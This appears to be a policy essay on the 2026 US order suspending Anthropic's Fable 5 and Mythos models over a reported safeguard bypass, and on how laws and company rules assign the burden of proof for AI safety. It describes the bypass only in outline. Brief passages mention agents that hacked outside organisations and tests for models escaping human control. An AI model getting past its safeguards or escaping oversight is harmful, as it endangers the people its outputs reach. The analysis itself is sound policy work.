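The two sides disagree about nearly everything that led to the order. The government's account comes mainly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, a White House adviser. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, report what Sacks said. Anthropic gave its account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and through unnamed sources.

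| | The government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass achieved | It made a "cyber weapon" usable | It found a few minor flaws that people already knew about |
| What officials asked for | A repair or a withdrawal, over hours of talks | A withdrawal within 90 minutes, without details of the threat |
| Why the talks failed | Amodei refused, and Anthropic showed a "lack of seriousness" | The bypass was too narrow to justify a recall |
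| Why only Anthropic's models | No other model had reached the level of Mythos | Other public models could find the same flaws |

Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow bypass. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic didn't object to the government having the power to block a release, but it wanted a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

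Another allegation became public without any evidence. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. If true, the allegation was the best argument for the order, and Anthropic had no chance to answer it.

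### The legal authority

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the government doesn't publish such letters, though Bloomberg obtained this one and printed it on 16 June.

The letter cited a law on interim controls for emerging technologies and a regulation about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China. But the letter excluded all foreigners, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Lawyers also doubted that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls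 to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had issued three advisory opinions since 2009 that treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face but the facts unclear.

A licence requirement also puts the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic needed permission to keep serving its customers, while the department could act without first proving anything to anyone outside the government. That might be acceptable for a few days in an emergency, but the letter set no end date.

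### Weighing the two accounts

Anthropic's comparison with other models strongly addresses concerns about what the Amazon researchers obtained. But officials may also have feared that someone who could get past the safeguards for an easy task might get past them for a hard one that only Mythos could do, and the comparison doesn't fully address that. A trusted laboratory could have tested this by trying the bypass on harder tasks in private and reporting only whether it worked.

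Anthropic had also helped to make the fear credible by saying that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the general public. After that, it could hardly claim that a serious failure of Fable 5's safeguards wouldn't matter. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that kept describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

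Outside specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the Amazon report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter against the order. Moussouris's opinion carries more weight than any one of those signatures, unless the signatories had also read the report, but Anthropic had chosen to show it to her.

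### How access returned and what came out later

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and over 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model. So the version with fewer safeguards returned first, but only to users the government had approved. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to detect and deal with security risks, help the government develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity.

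Commerce kept the right to impose the requirement again. In *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane complains that the letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had a reason to find fault because it represented a customer suing over the order, but anyone can check its complaint against the letter. The customer dropped the case when access returned, and the court never ruled on the order.

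Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail about the bypass. It reports that three less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's statement on the day of the order had mentioned that flaws were found but not that Fable 5 wrote this code. The omission matters little if weaker models could write the code too, but it shows why nobody should rely on one side's summary.

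Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so a favourable verdict on the old safeguards would be especially good evidence that the alarm was excessive. But Anthropic is our source for that verdict, and Lutnick wrote only that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which leaves open whether officials still believed the original allegation.

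The settlement isn't much evidence of who was right about the bypass, because both sides had good reasons to settle regardless. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and would have found an open quarrel with the administration awkward. The government risked shaking confidence in the American AI industry.

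### What happens to secrets as people repeat them

That same month, Senator Mark Warner said that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The claim spread quickly online. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), a US official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the agency's own testers had been using Mythos to check the security of internal networks. An official also told the Associated Press that the model had found flaws within hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) points out that finding a flaw is different from breaking in.

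Warner was the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and had spoken to the head of the agency, so he was about as well placed as any outsider to know what happened. The public still can't find out exactly what the model did. A voter using the episode as evidence for central control would have to choose between Warner's recollection and an anonymous correction.

The order also took Mythos 5 away from some of the NSA's own analysts, according to Defense One. Officials who restrict a tool because of secret evidence may not know who else in their government depends on it.

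### Mythos Preview in April

Two months before the order, Anthropic had restricted an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its own tests. It needed nobody's permission to withhold its product, so it had nothing to prove legally. But it was also asking people to believe that the model was unusually dangerous and that the partners it chose should have it first.

Outsiders could check much of the first claim. Anthropic described particular flaws that Mythos Preview had found, such as the old one in OpenBSD. The 12 launch partners and some 40 other companies could run the model on their own software and see whether the flaws it reported were real. The strongest evidence came from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon, which oversees the agency, insisted that Anthropic was a supply chain risk. An agency wouldn't normally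 use a tool from a supplier its superiors had blacklisted unless the tool was useful.

All this supports the claim that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws. Outsiders couldn't check whether an immediate public release would have led to serious attacks, because Anthropic didn't release the model publicly. They also couldn't judge whether Anthropic had picked the right partners. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The government suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Some news accounts identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said the AI company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company's access at the government's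 request.

That company, whichever it was, was in much the same position as Anthropic in June. It lost access because of evidence the public couldn't see, and it couldn't bargain for a settlement.

### Discounting interested witnesses

Nearly everyone who gives evidence in this dispute has an interest in the outcome. Closed developers gain from limits on open models, because customers who can't download a model have to pay for access to one. Open developers gain if there are no limits, and so do chip makers, which can sell to everyone who wants to run a copy. Officials may want to punish a company that has defied them.

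A witness's stake in the outcome lowers the weight of their claim because it makes them more likely to say the same thing whether or not it is true. Suppose an open-weight model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and both its developer and a competitor with closed models comment on it. The table uses invented figures for how often each would make a certain statement.

| Statement | How often if the model is dangerous | How often if it is harmless | Chance of danger after hearing it |
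|---|---|---|---|
| Closed competitor calls it dangerous | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Its own developer calls it safe | 70% | 97% | 7% |
| Its own developer calls it dangerous | 30% | 3% | 53% |

We would expect these companies to make the first two statements anyway, so they hardly change the estimate. The third is far more informative because it goes against the developer's interests. This is one reason to take Z.ai's warnings about GLM-5.3 seriously.

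Amazon's report in June looks like another statement against interest, since Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. But Amazon also develops its own models, and it's unclear whether the company volunteered the information. One source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

The number of companies that called the government matters less than where they got their information. Suppose that officials began with a 1% estimate of serious danger, and that a company is three times as likely to call if the danger is real as if it isn't. Calls from six companies with independent evidence would raise the estimate to 88%. If Amazon found the evidence and the other five only repeated it, the six calls would raise the estimate to about 3%. No public account establishes which case is closer to the truth.

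Having an interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, so the government could be right about Anthropic's product even if it dislikes the company. The California court found that the government's earlier measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes, though people may reasonably distrust that denial.

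A party's interests also matter less when outsiders can repeat the work. Anyone with Amazon's report and a copy of Kimi K2.7 can check Anthropic's claims about what that model can do. They would still need to ask what Anthropic left out, because an interested party can choose which true results to publish.

### Independent testers and confidential review

The most obvious remedy is outside testing. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AISI and several private organisations helped it test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that nobody found a method that broadly defeated them. The June order shows that even this much testing doesn't settle a dispute if the parties haven't agreed whose results will count. Government testers may answer to the department that wants the restriction, and a developer can choose which private experts see its evidence. It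 would be better if each side chose one tester and those two testers chose a third, before anyone knew the results.

Some evidence has to stay secret even then. A judge or a cleared panel could examine it in private, while the company would get an unclassified summary and a few days to reply. In a real emergency the government could act first, provided the order expired unless officials justified it to the panel within, say, 14 days. Under that rule, the government would have had to present its case against Fable 5 by 26 June. Anthropic would still have lost two weeks of business, but it would have known which claims it had to answer.

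Even an independent panel can be misled if it sees only the government's side. In the supply chain case, for example, a panel without technical knowledge might well have believed that Anthropic could switch off the Pentagon's models. The company's right to reply is therefore as important as the panel's independence.

### Publishing results without methods

People can often report how serious a weakness is without explaining how to exploit it. After the June dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for rating bypasses. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how little work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it.

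With such scores, outsiders could at least have seen where the two sides disagreed in June. Anthropic would presumably have scored the bypass low on the first two criteria, and Sacks would have scored it high. A tester could then have focused on those two criteria and published new scores without revealing the prompts. But the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would be used to judge, and the first criterion depends on which existing tools they choose for comparison. The scale also doesn't specify what score would justify withdrawing a model.

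A developer can also publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text of a confidential report. Once the report is safe to publish, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody has changed the text. This prevents the developer from rewriting its warning after the event without being detected, though it doesn't show that the warning was right.

### Who informs regulators

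Governments can also consult the public before they make rules, which gives people with different interests a chance to correct one another. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American government consultations about AI and found little sign that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

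About half of businesses' comments cited something their own organisation had produced, and the study found no reliable difference between businesses and other groups. Just 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses, accounted for 55% of all self-citation. A regulator who discounts only what companies say would therefore overlook many other organisations that rely on their own evidence.

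The study counted citations, so it doesn't show whether the sources were good or whether officials considered them. It also covered only what people were willing to put in a public document. In June, the companies that warned the government did so in private calls, and neither Anthropic's customers nor independent researchers could comment before the order took effect.

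## How laws and company rules assign the burden

In June 2026 the Commerce Department could cut foreign users off from Fable 5 without convincing anyone outside the government, because export law lets it demand a licence by letter. To stop a newspaper article, officials would have had to convince a judge, and they would probably have lost. Few rules about AI models use the phrase "burden of proof", but each affects who loses when the evidence is unclear. The rules range from letting a developer publish a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous to forbidding anyone to build it until somebody shows that it is safe.

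### Newspapers, medicines and chemicals

American courts put a very heavy burden on a government that tries to stop a publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three, citing "a heavy presumption" against any such restraint. Justice Potter Stewart would have stopped publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Hardly any forecast about a new technology could be certain enough to meet that standard.

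In 1979 Judge Robert Warren found that the government had met a similar standard when it tried to stop The Progressive, a small magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He doubted that the article would enable anyone to build a bomb in a basement, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe its rights, while wrongly ruling against the government might help cause a nuclear war, so he blocked the article. About six months later a newspaper printed much the same information, and the government dropped the case.

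It is uncertain whether these precedents protect model weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read a model's three trillion weights for ideas in the same way, though researchers do study them. If weights count as speech, a licensing authority would also have to deal with *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required the censor to approve a film promptly or go to court, and held that the burden of proof "must rest on the censor".

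For medicines, American law now puts most of the burden of proof on the company. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. Since Congress changed the law in 1962, a company has had to wait for approval and convince the FDA with adequate safety tests and "substantial evidence" that the drug works.

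Companies can meet that burden, since the FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. A drug's harms fall mostly on the people who take it, so a trial with a few thousand volunteers can show how often those harms occur. An AI model could pass a trial of that size with no bad results even if one user in ten million would turn it into a weapon.

European chemicals law divides the burden into stages. Under the rule "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data. Registration is mainly a burden of production, and a company can sell a registered substance without first proving it safe. Authorities that want to restrict a substance generally have to show an "unacceptable risk", so a company can sell most chemicals while the evidence is unclear. For some of the most hazardous substances, the company must first show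 that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

### Voluntary review in Washington

The federal rules for AI models are much less demanding than the chemicals law. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing agencies to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could give the government access to their most capable models "for a period of up to 30 days" before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking capabilities.

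This order doesn't require developers to prove anything, and it doesn't let the government stop a release by proving something itself. It also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* explains that participating developers still decide when to release. A developer can therefore release a model even if the test results are unclear or alarming.

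That default was deliberate. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that Trump had cancelled a stricter version more than a week earlier, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. According to a source familiar with the talks, some participants wanted a compulsory review, but David Sacks secured the voluntary version and the 30-day limit.

Developers still have reasons to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that companies which stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. The disclaimer covers only that section of the order, so it protects developers less than it seems to. It did not stop the Commerce Department from requiring a licence for Fable 5 under export law ten days later.

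The framework followed in August, but the White House doesn't plan to publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies can submit closed models for review, and the text states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. That priority is defensible, but a review before release is most valuable when nobody can reverse the release, and the framework's review covers only models that a developer can still withdraw.

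At the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a further agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for independent safety reviews and risk monitoring during training and use. However, EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) notes that the accord has no compulsory timetable or penalty.

### California's two bills

California nearly adopted a much stricter rule in 2024. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and to some expensive modified versions. A developer could not have released one if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person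 could easily find elsewhere would not have counted.

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan, take reasonable care and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year, but they would not have needed permission to release a model. To punish a developer, the state's attorney general would have had to sue and convince a court, so the state would have carried the burden of persuasion. The bill set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" risk. A developer who estimated the chance of a critical harm at one in a thousand could not have known whether a judge would accept that. Guessing wrong would have been more serious for a developer who planned to publish the weights, because the mistake could not be corrected afterwards.

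Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models and was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". The expert group he asked for advice later wrote the California report.

A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the duties to write plans and report but dropped the ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk. Since January 2026, developers with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million have had to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must summarise their assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney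 general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Any competent company can meet this burden, because the law requires only a truthful account of what the company did. A large developer could report that its tests were inconclusive and still publish the weights. The state would then have to show that the company had broken its own framework or misled the public, which is much easier to prove than that a model is dangerous. But a company with a vague framework therefore has less to fear than one with specific promises. California has since begun to add outside checks. In September 2026, Newsom ordered officials to speed up work on a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

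### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act places the burden on the developer once training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations. The model "shall be presumed" to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore to pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may try to rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not convinced, the model remains classified as a systemic risk, and the developer usually has to wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

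This burden is hard to meet because the developer has to show that something is absent, but failing to meet it has mild consequences. The developer may still sell or publish the model, but must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and tampering. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall doesn't remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

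Developers who publish their model's weights under a free and open licence, along with information about its design and use, are exempt from some of the technical documentation the law requires of others. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, so it helps small open developers but not those whose models are central to this dispute.

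Counting operations is also a poor way to decide who gets the burden. A common rule of thumb for estimating training operations is to multiply the number of parameters the model actively uses by the number of pieces of text it trains on, then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion pieces of text, which comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a stronger model from 2025, used only 32 billion of its trillion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion pieces. Its total was about 3 × 10^24, below the threshold. Meta would have to rebut the presumption, but with Kimi K2 the Commission would have to act first, using its power to establish systemic risk on other criteria.

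Enforcement of the EU's AI Act is just beginning. In the autumn of 2026 the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that had hacked outside organisations, and lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports this, citing Euronews.

### "Could not rule out"

Some companies have set themselves a stricter test than these laws do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need its third level of safeguards (ASL-3). It applied those safeguards anyway because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for this model, although Anthropic had been able to rule them out for earlier models. The safeguards included filters that blocked help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and more than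 100 security measures, many intended to prevent theft of the model's weights.

Under a "could not rule out" rule, the company has to convince itself that a danger is absent, so a weak test counts against release without safeguards. Under a rule that requires proof of danger, a weak test counts in favour of such a release. The laboratory trial of 2025, for example, was too small either to prove that language models help novices or to rule out a doubling. Under the first rule, a developer who wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a reason to pay for a bigger trial.

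The burden becomes harder to meet as models improve, and eventually no developer may be able to meet it. Developers of closed models can tolerate this because they can still release their models with filters. But filters are useless on weights that anyone can modify, and it makes no sense to protect weights from theft just before publishing them, so for open developers the same rule amounts to a ban on publishing.

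A company's rule also has a weakness, because the company writes it, judges the evidence and can change both the rule and its judgement. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes earlier promises by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if their safeguards fell behind, and complains that neither company had taken meaningful steps to keep them. Later in September, OpenAI did pause the training of its most capable models, after Florida asked a court to stop it developing new ones without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, relaying Reuters, reports that OpenAI will not resume until it has additional safeguards, but OpenAI still decides when those are good enough.

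### Safety cases

A developer can meet the burden more thoroughly with a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after 167 people died in the Piper Alpha fire of 1988. The operator must explain what could go wrong and why its precautions are enough, and a regulator decides whether to accept the explanation.

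*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make for a system's safety. The first is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. The second is that outside controls, such as monitoring, would prevent it from causing one. The third is that the system is trustworthy enough to behave well despite being able to cause a catastrophe. The fourth, which depends on AI advisers becoming more reliable than people, is that the developer can defer to their judgement that the system is safe.

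An open developer can fully rely on only the first argument. It can't monitor copies on other people's machines, and anyone can retrain a trustworthy model to be untrustworthy. An adviser would have to judge every version that strangers might make. The developer could add an argument about the outside world, for example that DNA companies would refuse an attacker's orders, but its safety case would then depend on precautions it doesn't control.

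Even a long safety case can fail. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and had treated the work largely as paperwork. Someone who has to argue for a conclusion tends to look for evidence that supports it, so a regulator needs enough staff and expertise to look for what the developer left out.

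### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill with two prohibitions, one temporary and one permanent. The temporary one would pause the development of advanced AI, which the bill's official summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The EU uses the same threshold, but it requires developers who cross it to test their models and report on them, whereas the bill would require them to stop. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

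The pause would end when a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. No developer could bring that about by making a safer model, so developers would not really have a burden of proof during the pause. Depending on their view of AI, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or end it quickly with lenient rules. Sanders had proposed something similar in March. His draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public", a condition only Congress could meet.

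After the pause, developers would have a burden like that of drug companies. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would need to get a charter from the department, submit plans before developing a model, and get final approval before releasing it. Whether they could meet this burden would depend on rules that nobody has written.

The permanent prohibition covers "artificial superintelligence", and no evidence of safety could lift it. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Stan describes the bill's first definition as AI that beats people in most domains. The difference matters because "match" and "a broad range" could arguably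 cover some models that already exist.

The bill also forbids systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. Any fluent language model can write a convincing lie, so a developer could not show that its model is incapable of deception. Unless the department set some minimum level for these abilities, this clause would ban nearly every capable model, open or closed.

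Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar defended its strictness by saying that other industries aren't allowed to rely on voluntary promises based on their own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for compulsory rules, but most regulated industries also have a way to earn permission, which the permanent ban doesn't offer. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors in September but wanted "a more measured approach".

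### The suit to halt development

Seven weeks later the Alliance and three other non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying anything more capable than the best systems they had on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes reports that the groups also want to bar AI systems from directing research into more capable ones by themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems".

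In the lawsuit covered by Swenson (2026) in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the plaintiffs want a court to forbid models that nobody has built, but they bear the ordinary civil burden of proof. They have to show that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair, that it has cost the plaintiffs themselves money or property, and that a halt is the right remedy. According to Swenson, the groups claim a loss because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar claim by a doctors' association in 2023, so the groups may succeed in showing a loss.

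Much of the complaint's evidence about the danger comes from the companies themselves. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and a November filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These admissions make it awkward for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but they don't show that stopping five developers would reduce it. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Amazon are not defendants, and the best open model is about three months behind the leading models. If the five stopped, other developers that kept up their pace could overtake them within months.

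Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, objects that the complaint treats incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. People can't fully predict aircraft or medicines either, but they can measure and manage the risks. Hetzscholdt also thinks it will be much harder to prove that the law lets a court suspend a whole line of technology than to prove that AI is dangerous.

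If the plaintiffs can't meet their burden, the companies carry on as before. If the plaintiffs win a final injunction, the burden shifts to the companies. Under California law, a company that wanted the court to lift the injunction would usually have to show that the facts or the law had materially changed, or that lifting it would serve justice. It might have to show that a reliable method of control now exists, which nobody can currently do.

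The state seeks less in its own case against OpenAI, and that case is easier to prove. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies partly on the same unfair competition law, but it concerns the attack on Hugging Face in July, which it calls "entirely foreseeable". The attack lasted about two and a half days and left records. A court can decide whether OpenAI was careless that month without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

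### One unclear result under different rules

Suppose a large American developer wants to publish the weights of a model more capable than any existing one. The developer can't determine from its tests whether the model would double the number of novices who could make a dangerous virus or give them no help at all.

| Rule | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| Prior restraint, if weights count as speech | Publish |
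| The order of 2 June and the August framework | Publish |
| SB 53 | Publish, and disclose its assessment |
| SB 1047, if it had become law | Publish, and risk a court calling the danger unreasonable |
| EU AI Act | Publish after assessing and reducing the risk; the Commission could intervene |
| Anthropic's 2025 rule | Offer a hosted version with strong safeguards |
| Approval on the model of medicines | Wait for better evidence |
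| Sanders–Casar bill | Stop development during the pause; later, release only with approval, and never if a prohibition applies |
| The injunction that the non-profits want | Neither develop nor release it, if the developer is a defendant |

Under the first two rules, the developer has little reason to pay for a better test, because it is allowed to publish the model anyway and might dislike the result. Under the approval rule, it has a strong reason to pay for one. The regulator has much less reason to do so, because people will blame it for a disaster it allowed but will rarely notice a useful model it delayed.

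### Compulsory testing

Compulsory testing is a compromise in which developers must produce evidence but do not necessarily have to prove safety. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part and disclose material such as code and training data, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The minimum for a full year, $365 million, would ruin a university laboratory but is under 0.6% of the $64.35 billion that Anthropic planned to raise from its share sale in November.

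Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which developers of any sufficiently capable model, American or Chinese, would have to pass tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before the model could enter the US market. The tester could be an industry body under government supervision, a network of auditors run by CAISI, or eventually an international agency. The article points out that China already screens AI models before companies can offer them to the Chinese public, though for political content.

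The proposal treats open and closed models alike, but it would be harder on developers of open models. If later tests revealed a flaw, officials could withdraw a closed model, but copies of an open one would stay in use. An open model must therefore pass a harder initial test, which covers what strangers could do by retraining it. If it fails, the developer can't fix the problem with a filter on its own servers. It may have to train the model again, or keep it closed and offer it only as a hosted service.

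Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes starting with published tests and adding restrictions later, because a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust programme at CAISI. If testing each model required the kind of attack that OpenAI simulated on gpt-oss, with at least a million dollars' worth of computing, the whole budget would cover at most 60 models, with nothing left for staff. Officials can also cause delays. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

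Whether a developer can pass also depends on what the tests measure. The same article proposes standards that cover both a model's security and its agreement with a foreign adversary's ideology, and predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. It also mentions the Commerce Department's 2024 ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software, which was based on the company's exposure to Russian law and would have applied however well the software worked. If the government treated Moonshot the same way, no test result could help the company. Such a rule isn't a safety test, though it may be justified for military networks.

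Even a fair test delays release, and delay is especially hard on open developers, because people often choose their models for being nearly as good as the best closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. A 30-day test would have made that 94 days, unless Moonshot could have tested the model during its early-access period. Small developers would also struggle to pay for the test. A $1 million test would add 1% to the budget of a model that cost $100 million to train, and 50% to one that cost $2 million. A regulator could reduce these burdens by using a quick, cheap screening to exempt models well below the dangerous level, and by paying for the full test when a university or small company needs one.

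The law would also need a default for when the tester is late. If silence means approval, as it did for American drugs before 1962, an overworked agency could allow a dangerous model to be released permanently. If silence means refusal, an agency could block every open model without giving a reason. The film censorship rule suggests a compromise in which the agency would have a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to clear the model or ask a judge for more time. To get more time, it would have to tell the judge which result worried it and what further test would settle the matter.
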